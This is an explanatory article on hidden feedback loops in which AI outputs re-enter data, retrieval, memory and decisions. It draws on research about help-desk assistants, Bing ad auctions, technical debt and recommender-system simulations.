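# Hidden feedback loops when AI outputs re-enter workflows, data and decisions

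## How an AI system's output becomes its own input

A feedback loop occurs when an AI system's output changes the input that it, or a connected system, later receives. Such loops arise wherever an organisation stores the system's output alongside the material the system works from, or acts on the output and then records the result. They can improve or damage a system.

Suppose a company's IT help desk uses an AI assistant. The assistant drafts a help article that says temporary passwords last 24 hours, but they actually expire after eight. A staff member skims the draft and publishes it. A month later, an employee asks how long a temporary password lasts. The assistant searches the help pages, finds the article, answers "24 hours" and links to the article as its source. The answer looks better supported to the employee than the assistant's original guess, although there is no new evidence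 for it.

The assistant runs on a model, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical values fitted to a large body of examples, its training data. Some examples carry a label, the recorded answer that developers train or test the model against, such as the category a technician gave a help-desk ticket. The help desk also keeps a log, a record of each question, the assistant's reply and whatever the employee clicked next. The error came back through retrieval, which required no change to any of these. Before the model answered, the software fetched documents that seemed relevant and placed them in the context window, the stretch of text a model can take into account while it writes a reply. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a survey, presents it as a way to make answers more accurate by tying them to outside knowledge,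 but in the help-desk case that knowledge was the model's own earlier output.

*MemDoctor* (2026) tested a similar case by planting errors in the stored memory of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps and keeps notes as it goes. Distorted values raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points compared with a control, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. The increase was 68 points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, and 10 points when other records or saved images still did. Because the errors were planted, these figures measure how much a stored error affects later answers, but not how often agents store one.

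### Three routes back

An AI system's output can become its input through training data, through text the model reads when it answers, or through decisions that change the world or determine what people record about it.

Training is the most familiar route. Suppose the employee clicks "solved" on reading the answer, hours before the password fails. If the company later trains a new version of the assistant on its logs and treats "solved" as the label for a good answer, "24 hours" enters the training data as correct. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes retraining (fit the model to new data, deploy it, repeat) as the way every application copes with data that its own predictions have shifted, and as a closed loop between model and data.

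The training route also doesn't need a mistake to start it. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) uses the example of a fair die. If the die is rolled ten times, there is roughly a 16% chance that no 2 comes up. If none does, and the die is reweighted to match those ten rolls, it will never show a 2 again. A model that learns from a finite sample of its own output can lose rare answers in the same way.

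Druck and Smith's main experiments test the reading route, in which no one retrains the model. The researchers gave a model a question and a set of web pages to answer it from, had the model expand its answer into an article, added that article to the sources, and repeated the process. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations the answers collapsed, meaning the model ended up giving essentially the same response every time. Control runs without self-authored text (text a model wrote earlier and now receives as a source) kept their normal variety. A single self-authored article could set off the collapse, because the models cited their own text more often than the original pages, even after the researchers controlled for quality. The collapsed answers were less varied but not necessarily less accurate. The simulations probably overstate the speed of collapse, because they added no new human writing, whereas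 the real web keeps gaining it.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes between the propagation and reproduction of a stored error. An error propagates when it affects later behaviour, as when the assistant repeats "24 hours" to an employee. It reproduces when that behaviour leaves a new record containing the error, as when the assistant drafts a second article, for new starters, and copies the figure from the first. After that, correcting the original page no longer removes the error.

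The decision route is harder to see because the returning material may not look like AI output. At the help desk, the assistant's answer closes the ticket without a technician looking at it, so the correct figure never reaches the records. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a much graver example. A hospital model predicts that a patient will probably die, the clinical team moves from life-saving treatment to supportive care, and the patient dies. The prediction then counts as a success in the record.

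Feedback through reading or deciding requires no change to the model, so freezing a model does not prevent it. The law addresses this only in part. The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, obliges developers to reduce the risk of feedback loops in which "possibly biased outputs" end up "influencing input for future operations", but only for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. On a plain reading, this duty does not cover a fixed model that rereads its own documents. A more general duty in the same paragraph, on resilience to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems, may cover it. The high-risk rules do not apply until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside other products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

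### Amplifying, damping and hidden loops

An amplifying loop enlarges a disturbance with each pass, and a damping loop shrinks it. In Hardt's example of an amplifying loop, users click on what a recommender ranks highly, which makes the ranking look right and strengthens it. In the damping example, drivers crowd onto a road that was forecast to be clear, which makes the forecast wrong.

Engineers call amplifying loops positive feedback and damping loops negative feedback, but other writers use "negative feedback loop" for any loop with bad results. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out this confusion in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* and prefer to ask whether the system settles, and where. A damping loop may fail to settle: if every driver responds to a traffic forecast by switching to a second road, the next forecast sends them all back. An amplifying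 loop may level off when the quantity it amplifies reaches a limit. The important measure is the loop gain, which is how much of an error remains after each pass.

The same feedback loop can improve or worsen a system's results. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, gave agents a memory of past tasks and solutions, from which the software retrieved the most similar cases for each new task. One agent answered clinicians' questions by writing code to query hospital records. With a fixed memory of 100 correct examples, it got 16.9% of the answers right. When it stored every attempt, right or wrong, accuracy fell to 13.0%. When it stored only the attempts that matched the known right answer, accuracy rose to 38.9%. The known answers served as an outside check because they were evidence about the truth that the model did not influence.

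A cheaper filter, in which a language model judged what to keep, had mixed results. The hospital agent reached 31.4%, but a driving agent dropped to 37.0%, below the 40.5% it scored with its fixed memory. Most of these runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model by current standards, and the absolute scores matter less than the gap between storing everything and storing only what had passed a check.

Loops also differ in how easy they are to find. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data, and the team that trains it can see both the model's outputs and the data they affect. In a hidden loop, systems influence each other, or themselves, through the world or through shared records, with no declared connection. The distinction comes from *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 Google paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues. The help article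 is a simple hidden loop. A worse one would appear if another department bought a tool that gives low priority to tickets whose questions a help page already answers. Technicians would then see fewer password tickets, the article would receive fewer corrections, and neither team's diagram would show a loop.

### Why a loop is not ordinary drift

Models also go wrong because of changes they did not cause, such as shifts in customers' habits, the closure of a product line or an ageing population. A change over time in the data a model receives is called concept drift. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, divide it by cause. Performative drift comes from the predictions of a deployed model, and intrinsic drift comes from anything else. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the change would still have happened without the model.

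Whether retraining, the standard repair, works depends on what caused the data to change. If a hospital's patients are getting older on average for reasons unrelated to its predictive model, retraining on recent patients is a sensible response. The model's own effects on the data are harder to correct. Fybish and Susnjak's review uses the example throughout of a model that predicts which discharged patients will soon be readmitted. Nurses follow up the patients it flags, and some of them avoid readmission as a result. The records then show frail patients who did not return. If the model is retrained on these records without any note of the follow-up, it could come to rate such patients as safe. The nurses would then stop calling them, and readmissions would rise again.

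*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which developers retrain on the shifted data, the new model shifts the data again, and a suboptimal model is in use throughout. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) notes that each update may bring a different drift from the last. Under some conditions, retraining converges on a model that no longer changes, but the fact that a model has been retrained is not evidence that the problem has gone.

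Gower-Winter and colleagues note that a standard drift detector raises the same alarm for both kinds of drift, so ordinary monitoring cannot show which is present. To tell them apart, their own detector has to alter the model's output. It replaces some of the predictions with an arbitrary pattern, reverses the pattern at intervals, and tests whether the incoming data follow it.

### Where in a pipeline a loop can close

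Pagan and colleagues identify five feedback loops, one for each part of a decision pipeline that the decision can feed back into. Without any loops, the pipeline begins when a person from some wider population comes before the system. The person has real characteristics that bear on the decision, such as the ability to repay a loan, but the model receives only measurable stand-ins for them, called features, such as a credit score. The model turns the features into a prediction, and a rule, often a simple cut-off, turns the prediction into a decision. The outcome comes later, when the borrower repays or defaults. The features and outcome may then be added to the data for the next round of training.

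| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system next | Non-native speakers get poor results from a voice assistant and stop using it |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | Recommended news articles shift a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | The measurements the model receives | A borrower gets a loan and defaults, and the credit score falls |
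| ML (machine-learning) model | Which cases enter the training or test data | An employer finds out how well applicants perform only if it hires them |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A lender charges a risky applicant more interest, which makes default more likely |

The sampling, individual and feature loops can all affect a frozen model's predictions because they change the people or data it processes next. The ML model loop acts through the dataset, so it alters predictions only when the model is next retrained, though it can distort the test results that managers see before then. An outcome loop closes only if someone reuses the outcome, for instance as a label. Several loops can run at once, and lending can contain all five. People may also close a loop deliberately, as when loan applicants open extra credit lines to improve their scores without becoming more able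 to repay.

Pagan and colleagues compared the loops by simulating a platform that decides whether to recommend an item to each of 1,000 users, who are split into two groups. For the sampling loop, they assumed that users who got no recommendation left and that newcomers tended to resemble those who remained. The group with less interest in the item shrank from 504 users to 89. In the outcome loop, a recommendation itself made a click more likely, and the model's estimates of users' interest, on a scale from 0 to 1, settled about 0.2 too high for one group and about 0.2 too low for the other. In the feature loop, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2, but each round of clicks supplied accurate new information and the bias almost disappeared. The researchers chose starting conditions to suit each loop, so the simulations show that these effects are possible but don't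 measure how common they are on real platforms.

In the individual loop, a recommender changes what people like. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, observes that such systems then treat the preferences they have shaped as the truth for later recommendations. Better measurement cannot solve this problem, because the data correctly show that people like what the system recommends.

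Pagan and colleagues checked their scheme against 24 papers, many of them about fairness in decisions about people, and it fits an assistant that writes text only loosely. The help article is closest to a feature loop. Publishing it changed what the model later read about temporary passwords, but the passwords still expired after eight hours. If complaints then led the company to extend the limit to 24 hours to match the documentation, the loop would have changed the actual limit and made the article correct.

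## Search advertising and the technical-debt account, 2013 to 2015

By the early 2010s, search advertising had a direct feedback loop. Search engines chose which advertisements to show partly by estimating how likely each was to be clicked. They learned to make these estimates from clicks on advertisements they had already shown, so they had no clicks to learn from for advertisements they had never shown.

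*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012, revised 2013) described one such system, the software that placed ads on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, and their experiments ran on this software. It held an auction for every page. Advertisers bid what they would pay for a click, a model estimated the chance of a click on each ad in each position, and the system multiplied the two to get a score. A $2 bid with a 5% chance of a click (10 cents) would beat a $1 bid with an 8% chance (8 cents). The highest-scoring ads took the prominent "mainline" positions if they cleared a minimum score, called the reserve. Others went to a sidebar.

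The model's estimates therefore affected what users saw, which in turn affected the clicks the next model learned from. There were also two slower loops. Users who saw too many irrelevant ads could learn to ignore them or move to a competitor, and advertisers changed their bids based on what their clicks cost and brought in.

### Why click records could mislead

Bottou and colleagues treated the problem as one of cause and effect. Engineers want to know what a change to the system would do, but click records show only what happened on pages that the existing system put together. As an example, the researchers considered letting the click model use its estimate for the top ad as an additional input when estimating the chance of a click on the second mainline ad. They drew 4,000 pages from three hours of Bing traffic, half with an estimated click chance under 15% for the top ad and half with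 a higher one, and counted the clicks on the second ad.

| Estimate for the top ad | Click rate on the second ad, all pages | Where the second ad's own estimate was low | Where the second ad's own estimate was high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| High | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Across all the pages, a strong top ad seems to help the ad below it. Splitting the pages by the second ad's own estimate reverses this conclusion, an example of Simpson's paradox. People who want to buy something probably click more ads in every position, and the model, which takes the search query into account, probably gives all the ads on their pages higher estimates. The split removes much of the effect of this common cause, but another, unrecorded cause could reverse the result again.

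The new input would probably have made the model more accurate, yet the researchers expected it to lose clicks and money. A more accurate model would lower its estimates for second ads on commercial searches. Some of those ads would then miss the reserve and drop to the sidebar, where fewer people notice them. Engineers could lower the reserve to compensate, but they couldn't tell from the records how the system would ultimately perform.

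A controlled experiment that randomly splits users between the old and new systems gives a more reliable answer. At Bing, such experiments typically took a couple of months. They also addressed only half the problem. Several advertisers compete in every auction, so randomly splitting both users and advertisers was probably impossible. The researchers instead varied the reserves slightly at random during normal operation, then reweighted the records to estimate what other settings would have done. They collected 22 million result pages over five weeks. Their estimates closely matched the results from a separate group of pages on which the reserves were actually set about 18% lower.

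Those estimates assumed that neither users nor advertisers would react to the change. Bottou and colleagues called this an isolation assumption and acknowledged its limits. A single page has a tiny effect on one user and a few advertisers, and the accumulated effect becomes measurable only after a few weeks. The experiment therefore measured the immediate response to a change but not the slow feedback loops. To account for those loops, the researchers proposed estimating how a very small change would shift the balance between the search engine and its advertisers. They said that extending this method to several loops at once was unfinished work.

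The Bing team knew where to look for feedback, but Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) argued in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* that in large companies, where many models feed into one another, nobody can list every possible loop in advance. They define feedback as the difference between a model's prediction today and the prediction it would have made if it had never released any earlier ones. No one can observe the second prediction, so their definition also makes feedback a causal question.

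Wager and colleagues, who worked at Stanford and Google, asked this question because engineers were about to connect a search-engine model more closely to other predictive systems and already feared that this would create harmful loops. In the pilot study, the researchers added artificial feedback to historical logs and recovered its approximate shape. This tested the detection method but provides no evidence that the search engine had a loop.

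### Loops as technical debt

Sculley, Davydov and colleagues at Google approached the subject as a maintenance problem. Their 2014 workshop paper, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*, listed hidden feedback loops among the risks of building learning systems quickly. They expanded it into the 2015 paper that separated direct loops from hidden ones.

The programmer Ward Cunningham coined the term "technical debt" in 1992 for the future maintenance that results from building something quickly. "A little debt speeds development so long as it is paid back promptly", Cunningham wrote (quoted in *Technology Ethics in Action*, 2022). The interest is the time later spent on code that is not quite right. Sculley and colleagues argue that machine-learning systems have all the usual technical debt of software, plus debt that is harder to find because it lies in the connections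 between systems rather than in the code.

Several of these debts help a loop form or stay unseen. Suppose the help desk also has a model that scores each ticket's urgency. It trains on past tickets and treats those that led to a complaint as urgent. The model writes its scores to the ticket log, where another team finds them and uses them to forecast how many technicians each shift will need. The forecast is an undeclared consumer, a system that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing. It also closes a loop, because staffing affects waiting times, waiting times affect complaints, and the urgency model trains on those complaints. Sculley and colleagues warn that undeclared consumers can create hidden loops. They write that engineers under deadline pressure will use the most convenient signal unless something, such as an access restriction, stops them.

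The forecast now has an unstable data dependency, an input whose behaviour can change without warning because another team or model controls it. Even an improvement to such an input can cause damage. If the urgency scores have always been too high, the forecasting model has adapted to them. When the urgency team corrects the scores, the forecast falls too far and the help desk has too few technicians. Complaints rise, and the next version of the urgency model learns to score tickets higher again. The urgency team sees the scores rise but has no reason to look for the cause in the staffing rota. Compilers and similar tools can list the connections between pieces of code, but Sculley and colleagues found far fewer tools that did the same for data.

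Entanglement makes the cause harder to trace. A learning system combines its inputs, so a change in one can alter the weight given to all the others. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and apply it to inputs, training settings and data selection methods. At the help desk, a rise in complaints could change how the urgency model weighs a ticket's wording, department and time of day. An engineer comparing the old and new models would find many small differences, none of which would show that staffing was the cause.

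The result is what Sculley and colleagues call analysis debt, the difficulty of predicting a model's behaviour before its release. They say it arises because live systems that update over time tend to influence their own behaviour. A test of the new urgency model on last month's tickets would use complaints that arose under last month's staffing. Even a careful test would miss the change in staffing that the new scores were about to cause.

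For direct loops, Sculley and colleagues considered the theoretically correct remedy to be a bandit algorithm, which sometimes tries options other than the one it currently rates highest in order to learn about them. Most teams used ordinary training methods instead, partly because bandit algorithms did not necessarily scale to the number of options in real products, so even a well-known loop could remain in place.

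### The web page and the trading firms

The 2015 paper gives two brief, hypothetical examples of hidden loops. In one, a system chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the related reviews. When one system improves, users click more or less on the other's part of the page, which changes the other system's behaviour.

The paper does not trace the full loop, but the effect might return to the product system. Suppose the improved product system begins to favour well-known brands. Shoppers already trust these brands, so they open fewer long, critical reviews. The review system retrains on those clicks and starts to show short, favourable reviews instead. These make the products look better, so shoppers buy more of them, and the product system's next training data favours well-known brands even more. Each team could test its own change and find an improvement, because the other system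 would change little during the test.

The other example involves the stock-market models of two investment companies. An improvement or a bug in one model can influence what the other company bids for and buys, even if the market is their only connection. Suppose a bug causes the first model to sell a share and the price drops. If the second model sells when prices fall, it pushes the price down further, which seems to confirm the first model's prediction. If the second model buys shares that look cheap, it pushes the price back up and damps the error. The same bug could therefore lead to an amplifying loop or a damping loop, depending on the second company's model. The first company cannot inspect that model, whereas a retailer could ask its product and review teams to share information.

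### What the account claims about time

Sculley and colleagues write that feedback loops of all kinds are "more difficult to detect and address if they occur gradually over time", which may happen when models are updated infrequently. A model retrained twice a year can pass an effect through its training data only that often. By the second pass, the company's products and customers may have changed too, which makes the model's influence harder to isolate.

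This claim is narrower than the idea that loops surface only after long and deep integration. It concerns how hard slow loops are to detect, gives no durations and allows for fast loops, such as the trading loop, which could unfold in minutes. In their conclusion, Sculley and colleagues also write that the full cost of technical debt becomes apparent only over time, but they mean every kind of debt, including tangled settings and abandoned code.

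The evidence for all this is the experience of engineers at one company. Sculley and colleagues credit the "accumulated folk wisdom" of their coworkers. They report no experiment on feedback loops, no count of them and no documented case. For the statistical side of direct loops, they cite Bottou and colleagues. They also mention that the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, but they attribute that loss to obsolete experimental code, not to a feedback loop.

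They also acknowledge that technical debt is a metaphor without a strict measure. *Technology Ethics in Action* nevertheless refers to estimates that debt in machine-learning systems accrues at a rate comparable to a high-interest credit card's. The 2015 paper gives no such rate. Engineers maintained these systems every day, so their accounts are good evidence that loops occur and are hard to trace, but they can't establish how common loops are or how much damage they do.

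*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to the word "debt" because it implies that a team could reach a debt-free state. The paper argues that feedback is a permanent feature of applied machine learning, because predictions change the world they describe. That seems right for ad placement, since any system that chooses which ads people see will influence what they click. The argument is less persuasive for undeclared consumers, because a company can find and disconnect them.

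### Applying the account to language models

The 2015 account assumes that models update over time, and its direct loops pass through training data. A language model can form a loop without updates or new training data, as with the help article. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) treats such loops as a basic property of agents with a memory, because an agent's decisions determine what enters the memory and the memory shapes its later decisions.

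Such a loop fits neither of the 2015 categories well. It isn't hidden, because the designers deliberately connected the agent to its memory. It also isn't direct in the original sense, because the agent's actions change what the model reads, not what it trains on.

The cycle can also be very short. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on a long series of simple steps, looking up values and keeping a running total. The models made more mistakes when their context window already contained their own mistakes, an effect known as self-conditioning. Removing older turns from the context helped, but this works only for tasks that don't depend on those turns. Asking the models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

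*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises the same experiments and notes that self-conditioning did not depend on model size. It disappeared when the models used a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, so the effect may be weaker in current systems that reason this way. The experiments still show that a loop can do damage within a single session, before any retraining.

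Undeclared consumers, by contrast, may be easier to create than they were in 2015. The staffing team in the earlier example had to find the urgency score and build a forecast around it. Retrieval software that indexes a shared drive picks up new documents automatically, whether a person or a model wrote them. Language models can also use text with little preparation, so an assistant's draft can become an input to another system without any engineer deciding that it should.

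Dependencies on other people's models also remain unstable. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that a company can accumulate debt because "the foundation beneath the application shifted", even if its own code has not got worse. Sculley and colleagues had earlier warned of correction cascades, in which a team builds one model to correct another, then adds further corrections until improving any single part makes the whole system worse. The 2026 paper describes a newer equivalent, the prompt cascade, in which teams keep adding instructions such as "do not promise refunds" until nobody can safely edit the prompt.

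A prompt instruction can also hide a loop. If the help desk told its assistant that temporary passwords last eight hours, the assistant's answers would improve, but every other system that reads the article would still get the wrong figure of 24 hours.

Some experimental evidence supports applying entanglement to agents. *More Memory, Worse Agents* tested several kinds of memory with different models on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. With the model Qwen3-Coder-Next, a method called ExpeL, which draws lessons from past attempts, succeeded on 88.0% of tasks, compared with 70.4% for a simpler agent called ReAct. With Llama-4-Scout, ExpeL succeeded on only 7.2%, compared with 29.3% for ReAct. A memory design that works well with one model can therefore be harmful with another. Each agent built up its own memory, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a company changed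 models partway through. The evidence that errors reproduced themselves in these memories was weaker, consisting of associations between earlier and later lessons.

*From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to extend the debt account to agents, but it has no measurements of this kind. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues took 31 forms of debt from an earlier literature review and worked out how each might appear in systems of agents. They connect hidden feedback loops, among other older debts, with corrupted memories and cascading failures. Their mapping gives engineers a list of things to look for, but it is based on reasoning from earlier research and does not show how often these problems occur.

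Treating loops as debt can also obscure their benefits. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied agents that grade their own answers and store both the answers and the grades. The agents tended to grade wrong answers too generously. The researchers proved that if an agent trusts highly graded examples more, inflated grades give wrong answers more influence, even when the software ignores the grades in choosing what to retrieve.

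The loop still helped slightly in their main test, where agents turned questions into database queries. Accuracy was 52.4% without a memory and 54.0% with a self-graded one. It rose to 56.9% when the researchers lowered the grades of suspect memories, using a method that did not need the correct answers.

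## Recommender systems trained on the clicks they cause, from 2017

A recommender system chooses which films, songs, products or videos to show each user. Like Bing's advertising software, it learns from responses to its own choices. Since 2017, several research groups have simulated this direct loop over many rounds of retraining. Their results differ on whether the loop makes people more alike and whether it narrows what each person chooses.

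### How a guess comes to look like a taste

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) describes a film service with two viewers. One likes drama and horror, and the other likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the service shows both of them a drama (exposure). Both watch it and rate it highly (choice). The service stores two high ratings for drama and nothing about horror or science fiction (logging). Its engineers then fit the model to these records (retraining), and the new model estimates that both viewers like drama. It recommends more drama, both viewers rate that highly too, and each round adds evidence that their tastes are the same.

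Both viewers rated the films honestly, but they were shown only dramas, and the error comes from the missing ratings for other genres. If the service had picked the second film at random and shown both viewers science fiction, probably only one of them would have liked it, and the model could have told them apart.

Many services record only clicks, plays or purchases, which makes the gap harder to notice. Unless the service also logs what it showed, a film that a viewer rejected looks the same in the data as one the viewer never saw. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call this problem algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. The records mix what users like with what an earlier recommender showed them, and the next recommender trains on those records.

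Feedback loops also distort tests of recommender systems. Engineers usually test a recommender by hiding some of the records and checking how well the model predicts them. If an earlier recommender shaped those records, the test favours models that resemble it. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, a film website whose public datasets many researchers use. The site recommends films by collaborative filtering, which relies on the choices of people with similar histories, so other collaborative filtering systems will probably score well on its data.

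### Sameness without a gain in utility

Chaney and colleagues simulated the loop with 100 users and ten new items in every round. Each item had a fixed value to each user, which the recommender had to estimate from behaviour. In each round, every user chose one item they had not consumed before, based on its position in the list and what they knew of its value. An item in tenth place got about 16% of the weight of an item in first place.

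The researchers compared four recommenders. One ranked items by overall popularity, one matched the attributes of items to each user's history (content filtering), and one used the choices of each user's social contacts. The fourth used matrix factorisation, which estimates a small number of hidden dimensions that explain who consumed what. A random recommender and an ideal one, which was given every item's true value, served as reference points.

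In one version of the simulation, users saw only new items, in random order, for 50 rounds. The researchers then trained each recommender once and let it run for another 50. In the other version, they trained it after ten rounds and retrained it in each of the remaining 90.

To measure how alike users became, the researchers paired each user with the user the recommender rated most similar. They then calculated the pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both had consumed divided by the number at least one had consumed. People with similar tastes should overlap to some extent, so the researchers subtracted the same pair's overlap under the ideal recommender and treated the remainder as excess homogenisation.

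After a single round of training, users became slightly more similar than ideal, then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more similar than ideal, and the excess grew with more rounds. Randomly paired users also became more alike, most under the popularity recommender and least under content filtering.

The extra similarity brought no corresponding gain in utility. Under every recommender, the users who got the least utility relative to the ideal system also tended to show the most excess overlap with their nearest neighbour. This correlation across users doesn't establish that homogenisation caused the loss. Someone whose unusual tastes the model describes badly could easily show both low utility and excess overlap.

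The loop in this simulation distorted the recommender's estimates of users without changing their tastes, unlike the individual loop described by Pagan and colleagues, in which recommendations alter what people like.

### Whether feedback causes the sameness

The contrast between single and repeated training suggests that feedback was responsible, but the repeatedly trained recommender also started from ten rounds of random exposure instead of 50 and later had far more data. A model can also make users look alike because it describes them with too few dimensions.

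Krauth and colleagues separated feedback from these other causes by running two copies of a matrix factorisation model. One learned from users' ratings of the items it had recommended, and the other from ratings of items chosen at random. Both made recommendations in the ordinary way, so the difference between them measured the effect of feedback.

In a reconstruction of Chaney and colleagues' simulation, the copy of the recommender that learned from random items made users more alike than the copy that learned from feedback, so feedback appeared to reduce homogenisation. In a second simulation, based on real MovieLens ratings, feedback increased it. Krauth and colleagues concluded that a model's built-in assumptions and the amount of data it has can matter more than feedback does.

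They did find that feedback reduced accuracy. One correction was to give more weight to ratings of items the system had been unlikely to recommend. This improved predictions in both simulations but reduced homogenisation only in the MovieLens one.

This weakens the causal claim in the 2017 paper but doesn't overturn its measurements, in which users became more alike than the ideal recommender would have made them. Krauth and colleagues also reran only matrix factorisation. A popularity recommender gives everyone the same list, so it will tend to make users alike whether or not anyone retrains it.

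### Why studies disagree about diversity

A recommender can affect the variety in one person's choices differently from the variety in everyone's choices combined. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues examined both in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), using the purchase records of 2,191 Amazon customers. They simulated two years of shopping and retrained the recommender every month. They varied the adoption rate, which is the probability that a customer picks from the recommended list instead of choosing independently.

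The study measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when purchases are spread evenly across items and approaches one when a few items account for nearly all of them. From no adoption to full adoption, the average customer's coefficient fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the algorithm, so individual diversity rose. But for most algorithms, the combined purchases of all customers became more concentrated. Collective diversity fell by as much as 28% under LightGCN, a neural model that learns from the network of links between users and items.

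Whether customers became more alike depended on the algorithm. The average overlap between two customers' purchases rose by 110% under LightGCN but fell by 33% under NeuMF, another neural model and the most accurate one in the study.

Field experiments have produced conflicting results. Barlacchi and colleagues report that their simulation agreed with Lee and Hosanagar's experiment on a retail site. In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, Weng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that a randomised experiment on Spotify by Holtz and colleagues found the reverse, with individual diversity falling and collective diversity rising.

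Either result is possible, depending on what a recommender promotes. Suppose one listener plays six jazz tracks and four pop tracks a day, and another plays six metal tracks and four pop tracks.

| What the recommender promotes | Each listener's plays (own genre, pop) | Combined plays (jazz, metal, pop) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6, 4 | 6, 6, 8 |
| More of each listener's own genre | 7, 3 | 7, 7, 6 |
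| More of what is popular overall | 5, 5 | 5, 5, 10 |

Promoting each listener's own genre makes individual listening less even and combined listening more even, as in the Spotify result. Promoting pop does the opposite, as in the retail simulation. LightGCN had the second effect at full adoption, when it recommended only the 20 most popular items.

The simulations measured individual diversity with a Gini coefficient calculated only over the items each customer had bought. A customer who buys only coffee and vitamins, in equal amounts, therefore counts as perfectly diverse, while one who buys ten packs of coffee and one each of nine other products scores much worse. Individual diversity can rise on this measure without anyone discovering anything new, so a study that counted new artists or genres could reach a different conclusion.

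A third difference is the choice of comparison. A follow-up paper, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), simulated two years of Amazon shopping and Last.fm listening with eight recommenders. When it compared final results across adoption rates, individual diversity was generally higher where people relied more on recommendations, clearly so for music but only mildly for shopping. When it held the adoption rate constant and followed people over time, individual diversity fell under every recommender in both datasets, although it started higher where people relied more on recommendations.

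In the 2026 paper's simulation, individual diversity fell at every adoption rate, including zero, where people ignored the recommender's suggestions. The recommender therefore can't be the whole cause of the decline, which the paper attributes to the feedback loop. When the simulated people chose for themselves, 40% of their options came from what they had consumed before and another 40% from what was currently popular. These assumptions create a loop even without a recommender, because past choices affect later options.

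The kind of catalogue also seems to matter. At full adoption, three of the recommenders more than doubled the overlap between Amazon customers. The largest increase on Last.fm was about 15%, probably because there were far more artists and listeners had less in common to begin with. A finding about one algorithm in one market is therefore weak evidence about another.

### Restaurants that stop receiving visits

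Unlike songs, restaurants have limited seating, and customers must be able to reach them. Weng and colleagues built these limits into a simulation of Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. They took the daily schedules of 4,000 to 8,000 residents per area from phone location data. They kept the times of all trips and changed only the destinations of food trips.

For each food trip, a recommender listed up to 20 venues within a realistic distance that still had capacity that week. In the main version, the resident always chose one of them. At the end of each week, the researchers retrained the recommender on the previous four months of visits, including those it had caused. They repeated this for about three simulated years. They also ran an out-of-loop control, a copy of each recommender that they trained only once.

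The researchers counted a venue as lost if no simulated resident had visited it in the previous three months. Over the last six months, the average share of lost venues was between 21% and 71% with weekly retraining, depending on the area and algorithm, and between 5% and 30% without it. Retraining accounted for 55% to 75% of the loss. The Boston results show how much the algorithm mattered:

| How the algorithm ranks venues | Lost, retrained weekly | Lost, trained once | Income segregation, retrained weekly |
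|---|---|---|---|
| By the resident's own past visits | 45.8% | 15.1% | 0.353 |
| By similarity to venues the resident has visited | 21.0% | 5.1% | 0.283 |
| By the visits of people with similar histories | 61.8% | 19.3% | 0.225 |
| By where people usually go next | 47.1% | 12.0% | 0.182 |

Venues disappeared because the recommender learned only from recent visits. A restaurant with no visits for four months dropped out of the training data, so the recommender stopped suggesting it. In the main version, residents went only where the recommender sent them, so nobody could rediscover it by walking past. This assumption probably exaggerates the loss, since fewer venues lost all their visits when the researchers had residents follow recommendations on only 25% to 75% of food trips in Boston.

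A venue lost in the simulation does not correspond to a closed restaurant either. The simulated residents were a small part of each area's population, and the model did not include advertising, price changes or other ways for a business to respond. The finding that at least a fifth of venues disappeared applies to the four main algorithms. LightGCN, which the researchers tested only in Boston, lost 17.8%. It had concentrated demand most in the Amazon simulation but lost fewer venues here than any of the four, possibly because distance and capacity limits prevented it from sending everyone to the same places.

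The last column of the table measures how unevenly a resident's time is divided among people from four income groups, from zero for an even mix to one if the resident meets only one group. Residents' actual visits in Boston scored 0.291. Retraining increased segregation under the first algorithm, which keeps returning people to familiar places. It reduced segregation under the last two, which send people from different neighbourhoods to the same venues, so the same loop improved this outcome while worsening another.

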